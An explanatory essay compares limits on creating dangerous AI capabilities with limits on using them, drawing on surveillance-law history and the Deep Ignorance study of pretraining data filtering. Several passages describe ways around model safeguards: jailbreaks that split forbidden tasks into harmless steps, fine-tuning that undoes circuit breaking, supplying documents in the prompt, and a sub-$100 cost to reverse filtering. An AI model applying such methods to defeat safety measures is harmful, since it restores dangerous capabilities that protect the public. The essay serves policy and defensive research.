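# Preventing dangerous AI capabilities from being created versus restricting their use

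## Limits on making a capability and limits on using it

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as writing working software or explaining how a virus enters a cell. Some capabilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, and there are two broad ways to guard against them. A creation limit keeps a model from gaining the capability, while a use limit restricts who may use an existing capability and for what purposes. Privacy law has an older version of this distinction, in which a collection limit stops anyone from gathering or keeping certain data and a use limit governs what people may do with data that already exists. Both kinds of limit can look strict on paper, but they differ in what happens when somebody breaks the rule.

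### Two phone companies

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the US telecommunications regulator against AT&T, explains that a network must know roughly where a phone is to connect a call. Imagine two phone companies that both have this information. Company A deletes it after connecting the call, while Company B stores it with the time.

Real American carriers behave like Company B. They store time-stamped location records for business purposes, and in *Carpenter v. United States*, prosecutors used 127 days of these records to show that a suspect's phone had been near four robberies (Justia, 2018). Since the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in that case, police have needed a warrant to get such records from a phone company (McCubbin, *Summary*, Lawfare, 2018). In June 2026, the Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* to the location histories that Google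 had stored for its users.

As long as everybody obeys, customers of both companies are fairly safe, and Company B can also help to solve a murder. Now suppose an employee disobeys. A Verizon network technician in Alabama, Daniel Traeger, admitted selling a private investigator hundreds of customers' call and location records between 2009 and 2014, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Alabama, announced in *Former Wireless Phone Company Employees Charged with Selling Customer Information*. A salesman at AT&T sold customer records to the same investigator. No warrant rule stood in their way, because a warrant rule constrains people who ask the company for data, and these two already had it on their screens. At Company A, Traeger would have had no location history to sell. (He could still have sold the call records.)

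The case of a dishonest official is less favourable to Company A. Cory Hutcheson, a sheriff in Missouri, had an account with Securus, a firm that let police locate phones through access that AT&T and other carriers sold. He had to upload a legal document authorising each search. Instead, he uploaded a health insurance policy, a car insurance policy and pages of training material, and the system returned the location immediately, regardless of the document. According to the FCC, Hutcheson made thousands of requests and located hundreds of people this way. AT&T could not identify the improper requests because each one came with a consent record identical to those for a service it had approved.

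Company A's policy would not have stopped any of this. Hutcheson wanted phones' current locations, and a network must have that information. A rule against keeping records protects only past locations. The searches stopped because AT&T cut off Securus's access in May 2018, after a newspaper had exposed it. The FCC did not fine AT&T until 2024, when it imposed a penalty of about $57 million. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that carriers need not pay such fines right away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026).

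Foreign governments have no reason to care about American warrants. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and copied information that American police had requested under court orders. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the stolen records showed where, when and with whom customers were communicating. Hackers who broke into Company A could monitor phones while they had access to its network, but they would find no stored records to steal.

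A customer's own government can also change the rule. If a legislature repealed the warrant requirement, the government could immediately obtain Company B's whole archive without a warrant, including records that customers had generated under the old law. The same government could order Company A to start recording, but it would get only what came after the order. Google became more like Company A when it announced in 2023 that it would keep location histories on users' phones instead of its own servers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did Google Just Defeat Every Geofence Warrant?* (2023) explained that "records never kept are records that cannot be turned over." The article also described the change as a loss, since those records had helped to solve cold murder and armed robbery cases. Privacy lawyers have long argued over whether the added privacy justifies losing such evidence.

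### How a language model gains a capability

Surveillance happens in stages, and a rule can apply at any of them. Brookings' *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* lists four: a computer collects the data, a computer processes it, a person inside the programme sees the result, and the result is made public. Developers also build language models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes in order.

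Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. The training software responds to errors by slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The model learns chemistry without anyone programming it in, because some of the text is about chemistry and knowing some chemistry helps the model predict that text.

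Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, or let it attempt problems and reward it when the mathematics is correct or the code runs. The second method, called reinforcement learning, can build skill in an area even if the developer supplies only problems and a way to grade them, without new reading material.

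After training, the developer connects the model to a search engine, a machine on which it can run code, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. A model with a search engine can answer questions using pages that were not in its training data. A model also tends to do better on hard problems when it has more computing time. So what a system can do depends on more than its weights, and a developer who has kept a subject out of the weights may give the model access to it again by adding search.

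### Where a limit can attach

The measures that developers and governments use, or might use, fall at different points along this process.

| Point | Measure | What it involves | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pretraining data filtering | Removing material on a dangerous subject before the model is first trained | Creation |
| Training | Capability avoidance | Not training a skill, training it less, or not building the system at all | Creation |
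| Finished weights | Unlearning | Changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge or skills | Disputed |
| Access | Safety classifier | A separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or redirects the dangerous ones | Use |
| Access | Trusted access | Giving vetted users a version with fewer restrictions | Use |
| Contract | Terms of use | Forbidding certain purposes, on pain of losing the service | Use |
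| Law | Statutes and treaties | Forbidding either the making of a thing or some uses of it | Either |

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, sort the technical measures in much the same way, into preventing a capability, removing it afterwards and constraining access to it. Removal can act as a limit on creation or on use, depending on what unlearning does to the model. If unlearning erases the knowledge, the result is as good as a limit on creation, though it comes later. If it only hides the knowledge, the capability is still in the weights, and unlearning is a limit on use. One way to find out which has happened is relearning, which means fine-tuning the model to restore what the developer removed and measuring how much work that takes.

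Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model trained this way may still have the knowledge it withholds, so refusal training is a limit on use too, even though it is built into the model's weights. A safety classifier is a separate program that runs alongside the model, and it works only where the operator chooses to run it.

Some arrangements combine the two kinds of limit. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines the knowledge behind a dual-use capability (one useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) to a small part of the model, so that the developer can cut that part out. The developer can then give trusted users the model with the capability and everyone else the model without it. This arrangement is a creation limit for the public and a use limit for trusted users and anyone who steals the fuller version.

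Contracts and laws don't change a model unless somebody acts on them. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose applying one of privacy law's limits on use to AI. Anyone who trains a model would have to declare its purpose, such as medical care, and keep to it. Under such a law, a hospital's model would be just as able to guess at a job applicant's illnesses, but using it that way would be illegal. That would help deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but would do much less to deter someone who stole the model.

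Limits on creating a capability also have a weakness, because they constrain one model but not the developer's later models. A developer that filtered virology out of the training data for this year's model can include it in next year's.

### Who breaks the rule

Whether a limit holds depends on who is pushing against it, and five kinds of rule-breaker matter here.

- An outside user reaches the model only through the developer's service. This user can lie about who they are, as fraudsters do when they ring a phone company and pose as a customer. They can also try a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its restrictions, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps.
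- A holder of downloaded weights has a full copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. They can run it on their own machines and fine-tune it as they like, outside the oversight and control of the original developer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out.
- An insider is someone whose job or credentials give access to a model, its weights or its restrictions. Traeger was one at Verizon. At an AI company the insider may be the very person who maintains the safety classifier.
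- The developer's own government can buy access, bargain over the contract, sue, or pass a law. Some of its officials may cheat, as Hutcheson did, but a government can also rewrite the rule and then comply with it.
- A foreign state is largely beyond the reach of the developer's contracts and courts. It can steal the weights or train a model of its own.

These groups overlap. A foreign state that steals a model's weights, perhaps by recruiting an insider, becomes a holder of weights.

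### Where the comparison with privacy may fail

The phone company example suggests that limits on creating a capability would hold against nearly everyone, while limits on using it would hold mainly against people who have to ask for access. But a dangerous skill is not much like a person's location records, and the comparison could fail in three ways, each of which needs to be checked against evidence.

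Keeping a capability from being created is less effective if people can get it from somewhere else. If nobody recorded where a phone was last Tuesday, there may be no way to find out. But Google is only one of many collectors of location data, and even apps like Candy Crush can pull it from a phone, as Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. Scientific knowledge is far easier to replace than a missing record, because people can look it up in libraries and journals, and a model with a search engine can read it. A capable model might also work out a missing piece from related subjects that the training data filter let through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as unsolved both which capabilities data curation works on and how the contents of the training data relate to what a model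 can do. A model that lacks a skill may also acquire it through distillation, which means training it on the answers of a model that has the skill.

Removing a dangerous capability can also remove a useful one, because most dangerous knowledge is dual-use. Someone who wants to patch a flaw in a program has to find it first, just as an attacker does, and vaccine research needs virology. Location records are also dual-use, as the cold murder cases show, but a phone company that discards them can still connect every call. An AI developer that removes the ability to find software flaws may be removing part of what its customers pay for. Use limits look better here because they can in principle allow a hospital's requests and block a poisoner's. However, the company has to be able to distinguish legitimate users from dangerous ones, which AT&T could not do with a sheriff.

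Classifiers, vetting and terms of use all assume that requests pass through the developer's computers, which is no longer true once somebody has a copy of the weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on data protection, counts giving weights even to a single known partner as a release that nobody can withdraw, and notes that whoever has them can run any number of queries and inspect the model's internals. Stolen phone records can't be recalled either, but they go out of date, whereas a copied model can keep answering new questions and its new owner can train it further. The only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights before they got out, and researchers can measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo that protection.

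## Government surveillance records: the privacy debate over collection and use

American intelligence agencies have worked under limits on use for about two decades, compared with only a few years for AI developers. Courts and auditors have published a good deal about how the agencies' limits worked in practice. The lawyers who defended and attacked those limits also publicly debated whether the agencies should have had the data at all.

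### The case for collecting widely

Orin Kerr, then a law professor at George Washington University, argued for use limits in the 2011 Brookings paper that divides surveillance into four stages. He observed that American law mostly regulates the first stage, data collection. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but officials who obtain information lawfully are generally free to use it however they like. The Wiretap Act likewise regulates the interception of messages much more than what happens to them afterwards.

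Kerr thought computers had made collection the wrong stage for most privacy protections. Detectives used to learn things by watching people, but computers let them learn the same things by combining a huge number of records that each reveal very little. One man entering a subway station is unremarkable, but four men on a terrorist watch list entering the same station within minutes of each other might be worth investigating. Detecting that pattern by computer requires records of everyone. Kerr concluded that where the public need is great enough and the surveillance works, the law should allow wide collection and then strictly limit who sees the results and what they may do with them.

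His example was an imaginary programme called MONITOR, set in 2030 during a terrorist campaign against American subways. Every passenger has to enter with a card tied to their fingerprint, and a central computer records each trip. MONITOR catches a team of bombers in Chicago. Then the FBI asks to use the fingerprints to solve old crimes, and the president agrees, but only for serious crimes. Agents are soon using them to investigate mail fraud and tax evasion. One Homeland Security employee flags his wife as a suspect to track her on the Washington metro. Another loses a laptop containing millions of fingerprint records.

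This is odd support for a theory of use limits. A clear rule about which crimes count might have stopped the FBI's drift into mail fraud. But presumably no rule allowed what the jealous husband did, and no limit on use helps once the laptop is gone. Kerr conceded that the government can't misuse evidence it doesn't have, but he thought the benefits were worth the risk if the limits were strict enough. His argument therefore depends partly on whether agencies actually keep to strict limits.

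### Litt and Cohn on where the harm begins

Robert Litt was general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In July 2013, a month after the press began publishing the secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken, he had to defend those agencies. Litt (2015) restated that defence in *U.S. Intelligence Community Surveillance One Year After President Obama’s Address*. Fifty years ago, he said, surveillance meant two alligator clips on the target's telephone line. Today a target's messages travel mixed up with everybody else's, and intelligence officers are often looking for people they haven't identified yet, so the agencies can't confine themselves to known suspects. According to Litt, they protect everyone else by restricting who may look at the data and why, and these restrictions are enforced with technical controls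 and audits.

Litt admitted to human error and technical problems but denied any systematic abuse like that of the 1960s and 1970s, when the executive branch spied on Americans for their political views.

In a 2016 essay, Litt proposed that courts weigh the government's interest against the actual harm to the person under surveillance. He said that a computer scanning someone's messages does no such harm if no human ever sees them. Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was suing the National Security Agency over its domestic surveillance. In *Protecting the Fourth Amendment in the Information Age*, Cohn (2016) called Litt's argument the "human-eyes" theory. She argued that it would let the government track and analyse everything everybody does, provided that officials looked only at what the software flagged as suspicious.

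Cohn argued that collection itself causes harm. Copying people's messages takes away their control over those messages, however the copies are used. People also behave differently when they think the government is keeping records. After the NSA's collection of phone records became public, groups as different as Greenpeace and gun-rights organisations reported fewer calls to their help lines. Computers also make mistakes that a human would catch. A coding error once turned a search meant for foreigners abroad into a search of everyone in area code 202, which covers Washington.

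The fall in calls is only moderate evidence, since it was reported by groups involved in a lawsuit against the NSA, and calls to a help line can fall for other reasons. But if the effect is real, limits on how the agency uses the records can do little about it, because people deciding whether to call can't see how well the agency obeys those limits.

Cohn also complained that the agencies wrote their own search rules, mostly in secret, so nobody outside could find out whether the rules worked in practice. The government has released many of the secret rulings, so there is now plenty of evidence on that question.

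### The phone-records programme

Starting in 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, ordered major phone companies to give the NSA their customers' call records every day. The records contained phone numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

This was close to the system Kerr had in mind, with nearly universal collection and a strict rule on searching. An analyst could start a search only from a number that the NSA had reasonable grounds to link to particular terrorist groups. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person phones 40 others, a single lawful search could cover more than 65,000 people.

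In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rule. Every day, an automated system had compared incoming records against an "alert list" of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the standard of suspicion. NSA staff had apparently thought that the rule covered searches of the stored archive but not checks of incoming records. The agency also admitted that no single person there understood how the whole system worked.

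Judge Reggie Walton wrote that March that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively." For about six months he generally required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search from. The oversight did eventually work, in that government lawyers found and reported the violation and the court then restricted the agency's searches, but by then the system had been running for more than two years.

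The programme ended because of doubts about the collection itself. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no threat to the United States for which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. By Kerr's own standard, surveillance that doesn't work should stop. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and bulk collection stopped that November. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a specific target.

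Even under this narrower arrangement, phone companies sent the NSA some call records it had no right to have. The NSA couldn't separate them from the rest, so in 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new law. It later gave up the system. Limits on collection also depend on people carrying them out correctly, though this mistake affected far fewer records than the old programme had collected.

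### FBI searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the contents of emails, calls and texts of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies may not target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, they can collect those messages too.

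The FBI receives the material on a small share of targets, about 3 percent in 2025. Its staff may search it for an American's name or email address without a warrant, but they must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and choose a search term that doesn't bring up too much else.

For the first several years, overseers found no serious problems with these searches. Starting in about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who reviewed them found more and more improper ones, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Many came from staff who had misunderstood the standard. The software also let staff search a long list of names as one batch, so a single misunderstanding could produce many violations. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's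 procedures, as staff carried them out, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The next year the FBI changed its software to make staff record a reason for searching for an American, but the violations continued.

A court opinion from April 2022, made public a year later, revealed that the FBI had improperly used the Section 702 database 278,000 times, according to McBrien's *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (2023). FBI staff had searched for crime victims, suspects in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd. One batch of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The court called the problems "persistent and widespread" (EPIC, *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702*, 2023).

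The people who did this were insiders with valid logins, and most were apparently not corrupt like the technician who sold phone records. They thought they were allowed to search. A limit on use can therefore fail on a large scale without anyone deciding to break it.

FBI officials told the AP that these violations predated fixes that began in the summer of 2021 (*Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence*, 2023). Searches had included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and the FBI changed the system so that users had to opt in. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and special approval for sensitive ones, such as those involving politicians or journalists. In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for staff who kept making careless mistakes. The court noted progress that year. According to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals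 FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023), the court also found that the FBI had searched for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

Congress made many of these fixes law in April 2024. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days. The law also includes the kind of rule MONITOR lacked. As the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains, the FBI may no longer search merely for evidence of an ordinary crime, with narrow exceptions.

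The number of reported searches fell enormously, although the counts for different years don't measure quite the same thing.

| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | What affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Includes searches of combined systems that held other data too |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 under the later counting method |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Approximates the number of people searched for |
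| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches made with an unrecorded tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Leaves out the same tool, which the FBI disabled early in the year |

More than half of the 2021 total came from a single investigation into attempted cyberattacks on American infrastructure, so the first drop looks steeper than it was. But there is still good evidence of improvement. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches for Americans, and that most of the remaining violations were mistakes such as typing errors. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts compliance at 98.5 percent for April to November 2024. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 percent.

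Those percentages cover only the searches that auditors knew about. In August 2024, four months after the new law passed, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff had another way to look up Americans. When staff opened a foreign target's communications, an "advanced filter function" let them choose from a list of people who had been in contact with the target and read those people's messages. The FBI hadn't classed this as a search, so nobody counted or audited it, and staff probably didn't get approval for it. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* pointed out that the Justice Department lacks the historical data to determine which of these searches were proper. The FBI didn't disable the tool until early 2025.

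The NSA had made much the same mistake with its alert list. Both agencies had a rule about searching, and both had software that ran forbidden searches under another name. New software will keep producing cases like this, because people apply a use limit only to what they recognise as a use.

Enforcing a restriction on use also takes many people. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched Section 702 data in the year after the reforms, and two offices were reviewing every search for an American. One of them, the FBI's internal audit office, had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 the FBI told its staff that it would fold the office into another division and abolish its director's post. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credited oversight with exposing the earlier violations and would not predict that the improvement would last. Several officials worried that the FBI had become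 too cautious. Some staff were avoiding searches because of the paperwork and the risk of punishment, and so might miss a real threat. If that goes far enough, the public loses privacy to the collection and also loses some of the security that was supposed to justify it.

Section 702 also limits collection. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. It stopped in 2017, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the practice has not resumed. Because the NSA no longer collects those messages, auditors have no searches of them to review.

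According to the same staff, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information that the NSA had obtained under Section 702, which supports Kerr's side. The figure measures how often analysts used the material, not how much it mattered, but it's hard to imagine a government giving up such a source merely because the FBI had searched it carelessly.

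### The warrant dispute and the lapsed statute

Section 702, the legal authority for this surveillance, expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

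In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to do so through the annual defence bill before power passes to a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal in the outgoing Congress. As of 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

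In June, two Republican committee chairs had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The branch of government that runs the searches would then also set the rules for them.

The main disagreement is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the records for an American's communications. In 2024 the House of Representatives rejected such a requirement by a single vote. Supporters argue that a warrant requirement is much more practical now that the FBI runs fewer searches, since courts would face a few thousand requests at most. Just Security added that it might even correct the FBI's excessive caution, because an agent with a weak case would get a refusal from a judge instead of a disciplinary hearing. Defenders of the present system reply that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully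 holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to the FBI getting a suspected tax cheat's returns from the Internal Revenue Service, which requires no warrant because the forms already belong to the government. The surveillance court has ruled four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that it is.

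### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Tax returns are an awkward comparison because Kerr had named them as one of the few American records under a real use limit. The IRS generally doesn't give them to the FBI for criminal investigations, and other agencies can get tax information only under strict conditions. Congress imposed this limit after Watergate revealed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon. Kerr remarked that the government is a "they" and not an "it," so stopping one agency from sharing data has much the same effect as stopping another from collecting it.

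In 2025 the government tried to get around the limit, which was almost fifty years old. The IRS made an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, and in July it began processing requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, which keeps an agency from using the tax system to find people it can't locate. But Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. The sheriff who uploaded a car insurance policy to track phones had got past the same kind of check, but in this case the agency responsible for the check had agreed not to verify the information.

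An early lawsuit failed because Judge Dabney Friedrich found in May 2025 that the IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement, as written, complied with the tax law. A later case concerned the IRS's actual practice, and another judge blocked the sharing in November 2025. A unanimous appeals court upheld that decision on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Because the ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, the court found only that the arrangement probably breaks the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

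The IRS had already given ICE 47,289 records by the time of the first court order against it. An injunction can prevent further transfers, but it can do little for people whose addresses ICE already has. Still, ICE had asked for up to 1.28 million addresses and received less than 4% of that number. The use limit protected most of the people whose addresses ICE requested because it was a statute, outside groups could sue, and the government obeyed the judge.

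Limiting collection was never a realistic alternative, since the IRS has to know where taxpayers live. The remaining weakness is that Congress could repeal the limit on use. When the administration complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court." If Congress repealed the limit, old tax returns would be as exposed as Company B's phone records.

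### Company data

The argument over commercial data followed similar lines. In May 2014 President Obama's council of science advisers published *Big Data and Privacy*, which recommended that policy focus more on how companies use data and less on how they collect and analyse it. Hardly anyone reads the privacy notices they supposedly consent to. Harmless-looking data can also reveal something sensitive once a company combines it with other data, and customers can't sensibly consent to the use of what nobody has discovered yet. The advisers thought it made more sense to ask whether a particular use harms people.

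Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, were not convinced, and asked in a January 2015 report on internet-connected devices who would decide which uses were harmful. They also noted that a large store of data attracts thieves, who won't follow the rules on use. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, objected that use rules are very hard to enforce against companies that analyse data in private. Companies can also attack such rules as limits on free speech. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2011, when it struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors.

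American agencies also buy data that companies have collected, using brokers, which can let them avoid getting a court order. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that the civil liberties groups that want a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches have also asked Congress to end these purchases. Otherwise, an agency that couldn't search one database might buy access to another.

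### Purpose limits for trained models

European privacy law is meant to control both collection and use through a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must say why it is collecting personal data, and it may not later use the data for something incompatible with that purpose. For example, a clinic that collects blood test results to treat patients can't sell the results to an insurer.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier proposed that AI models have declared purposes because they saw a gap in purpose limitation, the rule that personal data should be used only for the purposes it was collected for. If a clinic removes the names from its records and trains a model on them, the law may no longer cover the model, which can still estimate the health of people who were never patients there. An insurer could then use it to set premiums. So they want the declared purpose to bind anyone who acquires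 the model.

The FBI's experience gives some idea of what enforcing this would involve. Its staff's searches also had to serve a declared purpose, foreign intelligence, and for years many of them misapplied that rule. They improved after they had to write down their reasons and get approval, and lawyers checked the searches afterwards. A regulator could demand similar records from a hospital or an insurer, although a purpose is easier to state for a model that reads X-rays than for a general chatbot that people use to write poems, plan holidays and fix software.

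Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, makes the more basic objection that regulating use alone ignores the power a tool gives to whoever holds it. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), he and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a complete ban on facial recognition, partly because they expected its uses to keep spreading once it was in place. Hartzog's objection resembles Cohn's argument about collection. If the police can identify every face at a demonstration, some people will stay at home, even if the police have promised not to. His view also contradicts the slogan "regulate use, not development," which would leave lawmakers to wait for misuse.

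A ban also gives up whatever good the tool does. People who think the government should never have had the messages collected under Section 702 can point to 278,000 improper searches, but defenders who think the programme saves lives can reply that violations have since fallen. Hartzog's argument is strongest for tools whose legitimate uses are small or replaceable, or whose owner could plausibly rewrite the rules.

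Hahn and Alva would keep purpose limits in the contract but also build them into the system. A contract alone depends on both sides agreeing what it permits and on someone noticing a breach. Even agreement can be hard to reach, as when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over surveillance. The FBI's record gives some support to their idea. Violations continued through years of new guidance and training, and began to fall after the bureau also changed its software's default settings. But another piece of software, the filter function, let staff get around approvals that Congress had just made compulsory.

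## Language models trained without weapons knowledge

Pretraining data filtering keeps dangerous material about weapons out of a language model's training text to limit what the model learns. Someone who gets past the model's refusals or steals its weights should then find that it knows little about the subject. Whether this works depends on how much the model can learn from the remaining text and how hard it is to teach it the missing knowledge later.

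### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on biology. The team, from the open-model research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work, such as the genetic engineering of large viruses. The questions are harmless, but the team treated a model's score on them as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. They did not try to measure whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

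A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and checking each one carefully would be expensive, so the team first searched all the training text for key terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had picked out these terms from 24,453 documents about dual-use biology. About 92 percent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. It was meant to keep a notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but remove instructions for creating one. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

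The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mix with more specialised text. One model was trained on all the text. The "strong filter" model was trained without the documents that the word search had flagged, which were 8.42 percent of documents in the main part of training and 9.36 percent in the last part. For the "weak filter" model, the team also used the classifier to restore harmless documents, but only in the last part, where the filter removed 4.96 percent. For most of their training, both filtered models therefore relied on the word search alone, a crude method that presumably removed many harmless documents.

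Scores on WMDP-Bio can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore made two other versions of the test. The first is still multiple-choice but drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second never shows the model the options together, and instead compares how probable the model finds each answer separately. On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, though not quite as badly as models treated with a competing method after training. On the second, they did no better than chance. The team found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, including common sense and reading comprehension.

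These models were deliberately weak. The team stopped training them once the models reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio and used the rest of the computing budget for filtering experiments. It's hard to know how much of the result applies to a model that is far better at biology.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has the weights can try to teach the model what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords. Two passes through the documents came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 small updates to the weights.

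The researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a treatment applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Attackers can generally undo safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of further training, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as many steps.

The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models as ignorant as before. Treatments after training probably hide knowledge for the most part, so even unrelated training can expose it again, and a filtered model has much less to expose. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

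The team also tested whether false beliefs would help more than ignorance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the biology documents with errors in them, and mixed these into the last part of training. This didn't work, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even bad biology taught them enough of the vocabulary to make better guesses.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no particular knowledge to be abusive, whereas explaining how a virus spreads requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents.

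A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use the missing information if the prompt supplies it. The team wrote a 1,000-question test from the abstracts of biology papers and gave it to the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking could block this, but no defense the team tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

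In *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a model that searches for dangerous information would add little, because its user could search without it. That is fair for a small model that copies an answer out of an abstract, but a much more capable model could explain a paper to a novice and help work out why an experiment had failed, which a search engine can't do. *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering dangerous material out of training data as one "promising layer of defense" among several.

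### The price of undoing the filter

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. The original team's four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They assume the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and they note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

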